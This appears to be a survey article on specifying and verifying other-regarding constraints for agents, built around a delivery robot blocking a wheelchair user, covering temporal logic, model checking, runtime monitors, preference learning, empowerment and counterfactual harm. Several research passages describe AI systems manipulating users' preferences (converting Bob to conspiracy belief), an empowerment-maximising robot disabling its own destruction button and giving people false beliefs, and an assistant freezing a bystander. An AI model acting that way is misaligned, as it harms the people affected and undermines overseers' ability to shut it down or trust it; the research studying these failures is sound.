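# Other-regarding constraints on agent behaviour: formal specification and verification

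## What is an other-regarding constraint, and what does it mean to verify one?

An other-regarding constraint is a requirement on an agent's conduct that refers to the interests of someone other than the agent. "Do not leave a pedestrian stranded in the road" is an other-regarding constraint, while "keep the battery above ten per cent" is not. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It may be a delivery robot, a planning program, a reinforcement learner (a program that improves its choices by trial and reward) or a language model that operates other software. Specifying a constraint means stating, in a language with exact meaning, which behaviours it allows. Verifying it means establishing that the agent's behaviour stays within them.

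An affected party is anyone whose interests the agent's actions can change, including people who have no dealings with it. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, counts bystanders such as pedestrians and household visitors among the people an autonomous system puts at risk. In 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused its delivery robots after Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, reported that one had trapped her on a busy avenue as traffic approached. The robot was blocking the only accessible entrance to the sidewalk, according to The Spoon's *Starships Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident*. The magazine Policy Options describes a five-day study on another American campus in 2021 that recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, most of them the robots' fault.

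The running example is a milder version of Ackerman's encounter. A delivery robot and a wheelchair user share a corridor that is too narrow for both. The rule is that whenever she is waiting and the corridor is blocked, the corridor must be clear within two steps. A step is one tick of the robot's clock, say five seconds.

### Four duties

Regard for the wheelchair user could mean at least four different things.

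An other-regarding constraint could require a robot not to harm a person. If the robot parks across a corridor and makes her miss a medical appointment, it has arguably broken this duty, though definitions of harm disagree about cases that seem just as clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes such rules as negative prohibitions, which an agent must follow impartially towards everyone.

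Preventing harm is more demanding. Suppose someone has left a linen cart in the corridor and the robot could push it aside. The philosopher Bernard Gert held that morality only forbids causing harm, and helping is an admirable ideal except where a person's role requires it. Most moral philosophers also accept a limited duty to help. On one influential account in the same encyclopedia entry, a person must help when someone else risks serious loss to a basic interest, the help is necessary and likely to work, it brings no significant risk or burden to the helper, and the benefit outweighs any remaining burden. A robot's designer would have to turn each condition into something the robot can estimate.

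A third reading is that the robot should weigh her interests against everyone else's. In John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, for example, the right action is the one with the best balance of benefits over losses, summed over everyone affected. A robot carrying blood to an operating theatre might then be right to keep her waiting. This reading fits the word "constraint" least well, because weighing rules out no action in advance.

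Finally, the robot could avoid interfering in matters that are hers to decide. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as boundaries around persons. A robot that gently pushes her chair into an alcove with a better view crosses such a boundary even if it leaves her no worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that a ban on imposing net losses does not protect a person from interference that benefits them. In principle, a machine can respect a boundary without estimating anyone's welfare, provided somebody has specified the boundary for it.

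The corridor rule can express more than one of these duties, depending on what "blocked" means. If "blocked" covers any obstacle, the robot has to clear away other people's carts, which is a duty to prevent harm. From here on, "blocked" means that the robot itself is in the way.

### A limit or a price

Philosophers use "constraint" in a strict sense. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) applies the term to moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good. In Nozick's version, one person may not kill another even if that is the only way to stop a third party from killing three more, because the constraint governs what each agent does rather than limiting the total number of killings. Likewise, a robot under the corridor rule may not block one wheelchair user to stop two other robots from blocking two other people.

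Not everyone takes constraints to be absolute. Rawling's *Deontology* describes threshold constraints, which hold only up to a certain point, and Nozick himself left open whether rights give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A designer can write such an exception into the rule ("unless the fire alarm is sounding"), which is different from letting the robot break the rule whenever it would gain enough by doing so.

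The usual way of building learning agents allows buying out by default. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy specifies how the agent picks actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the corridor, the state is the robot's position together with whether the wheelchair user is waiting. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, or 5 if it is late. The quickest way to add regard for the wheelchair user is to subtract, say, 3 points each time the robot breaks the two-step rule. If blocking her once lets the robot deliver on time, it earns 7 points instead of 5, so the best policy is to block her. With a penalty of 6 the robot gives way, but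 it will block her again if a delivery would lose 7 points by being late.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the same solution as a constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example, which is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With the limit at 0.5, the solution is $x = \pi/6$, where $\sin x$ is exactly 0.5 and $\cos x$ is about 0.87. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$ for a fixed weight $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where $\sin x$ is well within the limit but $\cos x$ is 1, which is higher than necessary. If $c$ is exactly 1, the two endpoints tie, so no value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$.

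The example fails partly because $c$ penalizes all of $\sin x$, when only the excess over 0.5 matters. Penalizing only the excess fixes the example for any weight above $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such methods from their criticism. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) states general conditions under which penalizing violations gives exactly the constrained answer. Roughly, the gain from any violation must be at most some finite multiple of its size, and the weight must exceed that multiple. So a penalty of 6 works as well as a limit if a late delivery can never gain the agent more than 5, but the designer has to know that bound and usually doesn't.

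Reinforcement learning has a middle way, the constrained Markov decision process. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it over penalties because it separates "what we want" from "what must not happen". It counts violations in a separate running cost, and the agent may only use policies that keep this cost within a budget. In the usual formulation, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the budget limits the expected total cost. A budget of 0.1 violations per run therefore lets the robot strand the wheelchair user in one run out of ten, and only a budget of zero rules that out.

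For verification, the most important argument in Ramirez and colleagues is that stated limits support accountability. A stated limit is a claim that is true or false of the finished system, so other people can check it, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can be passed off as routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that weights suit soft preferences, and that a system may meet a limit when run on its training data but break it on new data, which is one reason to verify.

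### Writing the rule down

A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent. For the corridor it is enough to record two facts at each step: whether she is waiting and whether the corridor is blocked. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for checking computer programs in 1977, adds to ordinary logic a few operators for talking about traces. In it the rule becomes:

G(waiting AND blocked → X(NOT blocked OR X NOT blocked))

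X means "at the next step", so XX means "two steps later". The arrow means "if … then", and such a statement is true wherever its "if" part is false. G means "at every step of the trace". The whole formula means that at every step, if she is waiting and the corridor is blocked, then the corridor is clear one or two steps later. In both of the following traces, the corridor stays clear after step 4.

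| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A: waiting | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Trace A: blocked | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Trace B: waiting | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trace B: blocked | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Trace A satisfies the rule because she starts waiting at step 1 and the corridor is clear at step 3, the deadline. Trace B violates it because the corridor is still blocked at step 3 and the robot doesn't leave until step 4. The formula also requires the robot to clear the corridor on time even if she waits for a single step and then gives up, which its author may not have intended.

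### Four ways to check it

Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a model. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the most popular kind of formal verification and stresses that it covers all possible executions, whereas testing covers a sample. Suppose the corridor is three cells long and the robot moves one cell per step. The wheelchair user waits at the left door, so the robot can leave only by the right. If it has just entered the left-hand cell when she arrives, it needs three steps to get out. The model checker returns this run, Trace B, as a counterexample.

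So the designer adds a bay beside the middle cell and programs the robot to head for the nearest way out whenever the person is waiting. The search still finds a failure that few people would think to test for. She waits for one step and gives up, the robot resumes its delivery, and at the deadline it is in the right-hand cell. Once the robot is programmed to finish clearing the way, whatever she does, the rule holds in every reachable state. This model has at most twenty states (five positions, waiting or not, clearing or not), but realistic models can have too many for any computer to search.

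Theorem proving replaces the search with a mathematical proof, which people usually construct with the help of software. It could establish the rule for corridors of every length at once, provided a robot that starts clearing immediately is never more than two moves from a bay or the far door. Proofs can also handle the infinitely many states that arise when positions and speeds are continuous. Luckcuck cites a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps a sufficient distance from fixed and moving obstacles; their software carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. Theorem proving takes longer to learn, and its results are harder to explain to outsiders.

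A runtime monitor needs no model of the corridor. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) presents monitoring, which analyses actual executions, as a lightweight complement to model checking that is most useful for systems whose internals are not fully visible. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that software typically builds the monitor from the property as an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states. How much a monitor can catch depends on the property, and the corridor rule is easy to monitor because the automaton only has to count. It starts when she is waiting and the corridor is blocked, resets when the corridor clears, and raises an alarm if the corridor is still blocked two steps after the count began. On Trace B the alarm comes at step 3, when she has already waited too long.

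Runtime enforcement goes further and overrides the robot's chosen action when that action would lead to a violation. Luckcuck describes a vehicle that switches to a safe stop when its surroundings no longer match the model its designers verified. In the corridor, however, stopping is the violation, so the enforcer has to send the robot into the bay. It has to do this immediately, because if the robot idles for even one step in the left-hand cell, it can no longer reach the bay in time.

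### What the example leaves open

All four methods compare behaviour with the formula. The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification ("Am I building the product right?") from validation ("Am I building the right product?"), and a proof answers only the first question. The formula can hold without protecting the wheelchair user's interest in getting through the corridor. A robot that repeatedly blocks the corridor for two steps and then clears it for one satisfies the formula, but if she needs four steps to get through, she never does. A better formula would fix that, but it is less clear what formula would cover being hurried along, or having a machine hover at the edge of the bay until she has passed. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, use almost the same case, "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate",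 to illustrate how hard it can be even to define the property of interest.

The model of the corridor may also be wrong. The proof assumed movement of one cell per step and an empty bay. On a wet floor, or with boxes stacked in the bay, the robot can break the rule even though the proof contains no mistake. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap", and sees an advantage in monitors because they can check a model's assumptions while the robot is running.

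A monitor can also fail if the robot cannot tell that she is waiting. In the formula, "waiting" refers to a fact about her, but the robot has only its sensor readings. If the camera misses her, "waiting" is false at every step of the recorded trace, so the rule never applies and a monitor using the same camera logs perfect compliance. Luckcuck notes that even a static check of the robot's decisions assumes that its sensors are correct. Better cameras would not fully solve the problem, because a person who has stopped at the door to read a message looks much like a person waiting to come through.

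## Can another's interests be defined in terms a machine can compute?

The corridor rule refers only to whether the wheelchair user is waiting and whether the robot is in the way. The rule's author chose these two facts because they believed that being stuck is bad for the wheelchair user. To treat people well in situations nobody foresaw, the robot needs a computable version of that belief. Its designers then have to decide whose interests count, what those interests consist of, and how to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

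Any of these decisions can change what the robot does. Suppose it must delay either the wheelchair user by 60 seconds or a nurse and a porter by 40 seconds each. If it minimises total delay, it delays the wheelchair user. It delays the other two instead if its list of people leaves out the porter, if a second of the wheelchair user's time counts double, or if it counts only delays that people mind and the nurse and the porter don't mind waiting.

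### Three theories of what is good for a person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and most later writers have kept his sorting.

On experience theories, of which Jeremy Bentham's hedonism is the best known, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. In practice, a machine would have to estimate pleasure and pain from faces, heart rates or questionnaires. Robert Nozick objected to these theories with a thought experiment about a device that gives you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than experience. A robot could also satisfy a constraint based on an experience theory by deceiving people. If it makes the wheelchair user miss her appointment and then tells her that the clinic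 cancelled it, she may feel no worse than if it had told the truth.

Preference theories identify well-being with getting what one wants, so a machine would measure it by watching people's choices or asking them what they want. In Parfit's counterexample, you meet a stranger on a train, hope that his illness is curable, and never hear of him again. If he recovers, you have got what you wanted, but your own life hardly seems to have gone better. Defenders therefore count only preferences about a person's own life, or only the preferences she would have if she were well informed. Both restrictions make the relevant preferences harder for a machine to observe.

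On an objective-list theory, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. This is probably the easiest kind of theory to turn into a specification, because other people can check many of the items on the list. Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which include bodily health and control over one's environment, are close to a requirements document, though she wrote them as a standard for governments. It is harder to decide who writes the list and how to weigh its items against each other. A robot with health on its list could keep steering the wheelchair user towards an exercise class even if she dislikes exercise.

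Computer scientists have mostly worked with preferences. Preferences can be inferred from records of people's choices, and a numerical score for how much someone wants each outcome can serve directly as the reward in a Markov decision process.

### Extracting preferences from physics

Economists usually start with a list of people and a utility function for each, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that person prefers more. Oesterheld (2018) asked in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* where the list and the functions would come from if the world contained only physics.

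His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each hold one of a few values. A fixed rule turns each arrangement of values into the next. Nothing in this world is labelled a "person". Any pattern on a finite set of cells is a "structure" and might have preferences. A utility function assigns a number to each entire history of the world.

To decide how far a structure wants what some utility function $u$ rewards, Oesterheld imagines that somebody put the structure there on purpose. The function $u$ then becomes a hypothesis about that somebody's goal, and the structure is the evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, gives

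$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}$$

where $str@i$ means that the structure exists at time step $i$. The term $P(u)$ is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe. $P(str@i \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise $u$ would have picked this structure. The denominator adds up the numerator over all candidate goals, so that the results sum to one.

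In an example with invented numbers, a pattern repairs itself when neighbouring cells damage it. The only two candidate goals are that the pattern survives, with a prior probability of 0.1, and complete indifference, with 0.9. A chooser who wanted survival would pick this pattern one time in a hundred, and an indifferent one would pick it one time in ten thousand. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood gives 0.001 and 0.00009, so the probability of the survival goal rises from 0.1 to about 0.92. If the pattern instead fell apart at once, a chooser who wanted it to survive would be very unlikely to pick it, so almost all of the probability would go to indifference.

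The structure's welfare in a history $h$ is then $\sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h)$, the average of all utility functions weighted by these probabilities. If survival is worth 1 and everything else 0, the self-repairing pattern has a welfare of 0.92 in a history where it survives. A utilitarian should maximise the sum of this welfare over every structure at every time step.

So everything counts to some degree, and the formula needs no test for life or consciousness. Oesterheld assumes that rocks and similar objects get nearly all their weight from indifference, which should leave them with no influence on which history is better. This may not work, because every finite set of cells is a separate structure. In a world like ours, the wheelchair user, the wheelchair user minus one shoe and the wheelchair user plus the door frame would all enter the sum. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with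 trivial preferences might dominate the total.

Nobody can compute the formula, so nobody can check its results. The suggested simplicity prior is uncomputable, and the sums run over all possible structures and utility functions, so they may fail to converge or may give different answers depending on the order of the terms. The likelihood term needs an agreed theory of rational choice, which decision theorists don't have. Applying the formula to the real world would also require translating it into actual physics and knowing the state of every particle.

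It also doesn't settle how to compare utilities between persons. The functions $u$ and $2u$ describe the same preferences, but a person assigned $2u$ counts twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld explicitly sets this problem aside, though he mentions restricting every utility function to the interval from 0 to 1, which limits how much anyone can count. But then a person who considers mild boredom her worst outcome has as much at stake as a person whose worst outcome is agony.

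### Behaviour does not settle what people want

Oesterheld's likelihood assumes that the imagined chooser is roughly rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without such an assumption, behaviour places no limits on preferences. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which encodes what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. The first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, it is enough to choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

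Suppose the wheelchair user always takes the shortest way to the exit. She may want to leave and plan well, or she may want to stay and always pick the action that is worst by her own standards. If the first explanation has reward $R$, the second has reward $-R$ and an "anti-rational" planner that minimises reward. Minimising $-R$ is the same as maximising $R$, so both explanations predict the same action in every state, and watching her in other buildings doesn't help to distinguish them. A robot that settled on $-R$ would treat locking the door as helping her.

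Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and adding two minus signs to a program hardly lengthens it. Other absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, such as that she wants nothing and has a planner that replays her behaviour.

The weakest step is their claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which they argue for informally and label a conjecture. A sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest program that generates her behaviour. Occam's razor would then pick it, though it would be only a few symbols shorter than its negation. Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because the history of the universe can also be divided into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, and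 this doesn't seem to stop physicists from doing physics. But a physicist with an odd division can still predict every event correctly. The robot must also know which part of the person to serve and which part to treat as error.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply, but they do not conclude that it is hopeless. One such assumption would be that people rarely act in the way that least satisfies their own preferences. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do.

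*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the methods of economists and machine-learning researchers, shows how much an observer has to assume. With ten states and three actions in each, a reward function has thirty unknown numbers, but the observed frequencies of choice supply only twenty, because the three frequencies in each state must add up to one. The analyst has to fix the other ten by assumption. Experiments that put people in different environments might supply the missing information, but they would not distinguish the wheelchair user from her anti-rational double, because the two would respond to every experiment in the same way.

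People are often still learning what works for them, which makes their preferences harder to infer from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners known only to do about as well on average, in the long run, as the best fixed strategy. Their behaviour generally reveals the action they prefer in each state, but not how they rank the others. This would be a problem for the corridor robot, which often cannot give someone her first choice and needs to know her second. An observer can infer more from a learner who chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, though the paper concedes that this is not a realistic model of human limits.

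Many people also discount the future unevenly. They prefer 100 euros today to 110 tomorrow, but 110 euros in 31 days to 100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally isn't enough to identify even the best course of action, let alone the full reward function.

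Asking people directly brings back much the same difficulty. Developers of language models show raters two answers at a time and fit a score to each answer, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds the rater's limited attention to this picture:

log odds of preferring one answer = default tendency + attention × true difference in value

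An even split can then mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better and hardly anyone noticed why. Any set of scores fits the votes exactly under some pattern of default tendencies, so collecting more votes does not help.

In Xing's example, options A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer the better option in every pair, but they pay close attention only when comparing B with C, so the log odds are in the proportions 1 (A over B), 1 (A over C) and 5 (B over C). The best-fitting scores are then in the proportions 2.67, 3.33 and 0, so B ranks first even though most raters prefer A to B. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, contain cyclic patterns that go beyond sampling noise and that no single score per answer can represent.

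### Preferences the agent can change

The work discussed so far assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed while the machine tries to measure them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and models the human's reward function as something the agent's actions can affect.

In the simplest example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would initially rate this at −100, but once the system has made him a believer, he rates each further showing at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he is already a believer at the start, the system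 will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. Each either rewards influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour.

A delivery robot can do this without persuading anyone. If it blocks the corridor often enough, the wheelchair user may give up on that part of the building and eventually stop wanting to go there. Her remaining preferences are then easy to satisfy. The economist Amartya Sen made the same complaint about measuring poverty by people's desires, because people who live with hardship for long enough learn to want less.

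### Consideration as a term in the reward

A more practical approach is to assume that the agent already has other people's preferences, or at least guesses about them, and work out how it should use them. In *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the agent finishes its own task and leaves the world in some final state, from which others then act. The agent has a list of possible value functions for those others, each with a probability. A value function gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onwards. The agent doesn't have to know how many people there are or who they are.

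When its task ends, the agent receives a bonus or penalty that depends on the state it leaves behind. Two "caring coefficients" set the weights on its own reward and on everyone else's prospects. Alamdari and colleagues offer three main ways to score those prospects. The first takes the expected value over the list, and the second takes the worst value on it. The third compares each value with its starting value and counts only decreases, so the agent gains nothing by making people better off.

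The three scores can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose a robot has finished with a shared key. Its total cost is 10 if it drops the key where it stands and 14 if it returns the key to its hook. The next person to need the key is equally likely to be Ana or Ben. If the key is on the floor, Ana's value is −30, because she has to hunt for it, and Ben's is −10, because he works nearby. If the key is on the hook, each has a value of −12, which is also their starting value. The robot's weight on its own costs is 1, and there is no discounting.

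| Score | Key on the floor | Key on the hook | Robot returns the key if its weight on others exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −20 | −12 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Worst case | −30 | −12 | 4/18 ≈ 0.22 |
| No credit above the baseline | −21 | −12 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |

The threshold is the extra 4 the robot loses by leaving the key on the hook, divided by what others gain from having it there. In the last row, Ben's −10 counts as −12 because the robot gets no credit for making him better off than he was. Leaving the key on the floor therefore scores the average of −30 and −12.

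Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by the same factor doesn't change his preferences, and he still mildly prefers the key on the floor. But under the expected-value score, a factor of 5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1, and at a factor of 9 or more the robot never returns the key, however much weight it gives to others. Under the worst-case score, a factor of 2.5 is already enough. Only the baseline score is unaffected, because Ben never falls below his starting point and his numbers cancel out, but rescaling Ana's numbers would move the baseline threshold too. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the problem of different scales and suggest that the caring coefficients might correct for it, but admit that it is hard to say what the right values are.

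Like the penalty for blocking the corridor, all three scores let an agent act against other people's interests if it gains enough elsewhere. The baseline version comes closest to a duty not to harm, but an agent can still damage something and avoid any penalty by doing just enough good to bring people back to where they started. Much of the dispute about what harm is concerns whether the initial state is the right comparison.

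The experiments used gridworlds, small simulated worlds of squares that were common in this kind of work at the time. In one of them, two agents each had to build a box, which required wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. When both acted at once and the first agent gave the second no weight, it left with the key, and the rewards were −24 for itself and −123 for the other. With any weight between about 0.011 and 1, it returned the key on its way out, which lowered its own reward by one point and raised the other's to −33. Above 1, it let the other agent go first, and the rewards became −33 for itself and −25 for the other. A very small weight was therefore enough to produce nearly all the benefit, and raising it above 1 only transferred eight points from the first agent to the second.

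Another layout shows what happens when an agent gives some agents' interests much more weight than others'. The shortest path to the exit ran through one agent's garden, and its owner lost 20 points if anyone walked on it. The acting agent trampled the garden when it gave the owner's interests no weight, and walked around it when the weight was 1. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way too.

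These experiments show that the reward terms do what their definitions suggest in worlds where the experimenters wrote the value functions themselves. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how an agent would get realistic ones. They also point out that an agent facing a penalty at the end of its task might avoid finishing, but prove that it will finish if it is penalized for every step, future rewards count in full, and finishing is always possible.

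*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the method as a way to respect people with different values. Its example is a robot chef in a student kitchen, which should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens apart. The paper adds ways to combine people's prospects, such as giving more weight to whoever is worse off or having a group vote, but reports no new experiments.

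### Protecting what people are able to do

If wants are hard to identify and easy to manipulate, a designer could protect people's abilities instead. Sen argued that we should judge how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and several groups have tried to make a similar standard computable.

A simple version uses options, which in reinforcement learning are ready-made skills, each with a set of states in which it can start. In the 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues describe a reward that gives the agent credit for ending in a state where other people can start their skills. If every skill is equally likely to be needed, the credit is proportional to the number of skills that people can start. In the shared key example, the robot would need to know only that nobody can open the door without the key, not why Ana wants to go in.

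Another approach measures empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005 as the most information a person's actions can carry about the states that follow. If she has four actions that lead reliably to four different places, her empowerment is 2 bits. If someone locks the door and all four actions leave her where she is, it is zero. Empowerment is appealing for assistance because a robot can try to raise it without guessing what she wants.

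Raising one person's empowerment can lower somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in random five-by-five gridworlds that contained a user, a bystander and movable boxes. Some assistants learned to increase the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind took the bystander into account. For each kind of assistant body, the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

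| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze people, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it.

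These figures depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started out boxed into a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment only because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. If the comparison were with no assistant at all, the trained assistant would count as having had no effect on the bystander.

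Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the assistant had previously disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user earned less. They weight the two people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to favour. Measuring what people can do instead of what they want therefore still leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

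Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take on that comparison directly. They define power as the ability to attain goals, where a goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The calculation starts with the probability $C$ that she attains a given goal if she tries, reduced if it takes her a long time. Her individual power is

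$$I = \log_2 \sum_{\text{goals}} C^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1 so that reliability counts. If she can choose among four goals and attain any of them for certain, her power is 2 bits. With $\zeta = 2$, the value they favour, four goals that she would attain half the time add no more to the sum than one certain goal. Because $C$ always lies between 0 and 1, nobody's numbers can swamp the total in the way that Ben's did.

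They then combine people by the formula

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{\text{people}} 2^{-\xi I}$$

where a larger $\xi$ (xi) gives more protection to those with the least power. Further formulas aggregate $P$ over time and over uncertain futures, with a preference for steady and predictable power, and the robot leans towards actions that make the result larger. Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. One requires, for example, that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should improve the total.

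Heitzig and Potham describe the inequality aversion as strong, and they prove how strong it is. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, a choice between two certain goals. Taking away one person's last choice is never worth it, however much power it brings to $k$ others, as long as $k$ is at most $2^\xi - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, this protects her against one other person, but two others are enough to outweigh her if each of them rises above 2 bits. To protect her against 99 others, $\xi$ must be at least about 6.7. The formula therefore still weighs people against each other, and someone has to choose $\xi$ with a number of people in mind. Heitzig and Potham mention using their measure as a true constraint, for example by forbidding the robot ever to let it fall, but they note that the robot may then have no permissible action.

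Heitzig and Potham's analysis of small models predicts some attractive behaviour. The robot would offer people many choices but not an overwhelming number, and it would ask for confirmation. Under their assumptions, one confirmation before acting is best for a person who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Less comfortingly, the robot would usually let people pause it, but in most cases it would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose the power that its help gives them. It might also give people false beliefs about each other when correct beliefs would make them fail to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, but this is reassuring only if the formula measures the right thing.

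So far the evidence is nearly all theoretical. The 2026 paper contains no experiments. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) reported a learning experiment in a gridworld and called for tests with real people and for independent attempts to break the approach.

The robot needs a model of how people would act if they had each possible goal, but it doesn't need to identify their actual goals. This model is what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, which observation alone cannot separate from a person's wants. Heitzig and Potham take the model as given, and warn that a convenient but inaccurate one could lead the robot into "wishful thinking".

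Counting goals also requires deciding what counts as one goal. Suppose that the robot's model lists 21 goals for the wheelchair user: reaching the clinic, and buying each of the twenty snacks in a vending machine. All goals count equally, so blocking her way to the clinic reduces her power by about 0.07 bits, while blocking the vending machine reduces it by 4.4. If the model treated "get a snack" as a single goal, the two losses would be equal. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of goals and the level of detail among the things that could go wrong. They add that a robot could include its beliefs about people's actual goals in the measure. The clinic could then count for more, but the robot would have to infer what she wants after all.

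## When does an agent's action count as harming someone?

To judge whether the robot harmed the wheelchair user, we need something to compare her well-being with, even if we can measure it perfectly, and whatever it consists in. Suppose the robot parks across the corridor, she misses a medical appointment, and her score on such a measure (from here on, her utility) is low. The low score alone does not show that the robot harmed her.

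The most widely accepted answer is the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. A single execution trace can't show whether this condition holds, because it records only what happened. The account also gives awkward results when something else would have caused the same outcome. Suppose a robot blocks a corridor and a woman misses her appointment as a result, but the lift she needed at the far end was out of order. She would have missed the appointment anyway, so on this account the robot did not harm her, even though it stopped her.

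### Calculating what would have happened

Researchers usually answer "what if" questions with a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give the value of one variable in terms of others. The corridor needs only one:

missed = blocked OR lift broken

The robot chooses the value of "blocked". "Lift broken" is a background variable, so the model includes its probability, say 10 per cent, but not its causes. To find out what would have happened, we use the known facts to update the background probabilities, set the robot's action to the alternative, and solve the equations again. The missed appointment doesn't change the probability that the lift was broken, because with the robot in the way she would have missed it whether or not the lift worked. So there is a 90 per cent chance that she would have reached the clinic if the robot had stayed away.

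Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a measure. They compare the outcome $y$ of an action $a$ with the outcome $Y_{\bar a}$ that some default action $\bar a$ would have produced. Leaving out the context in which the agent acts, the harm is

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

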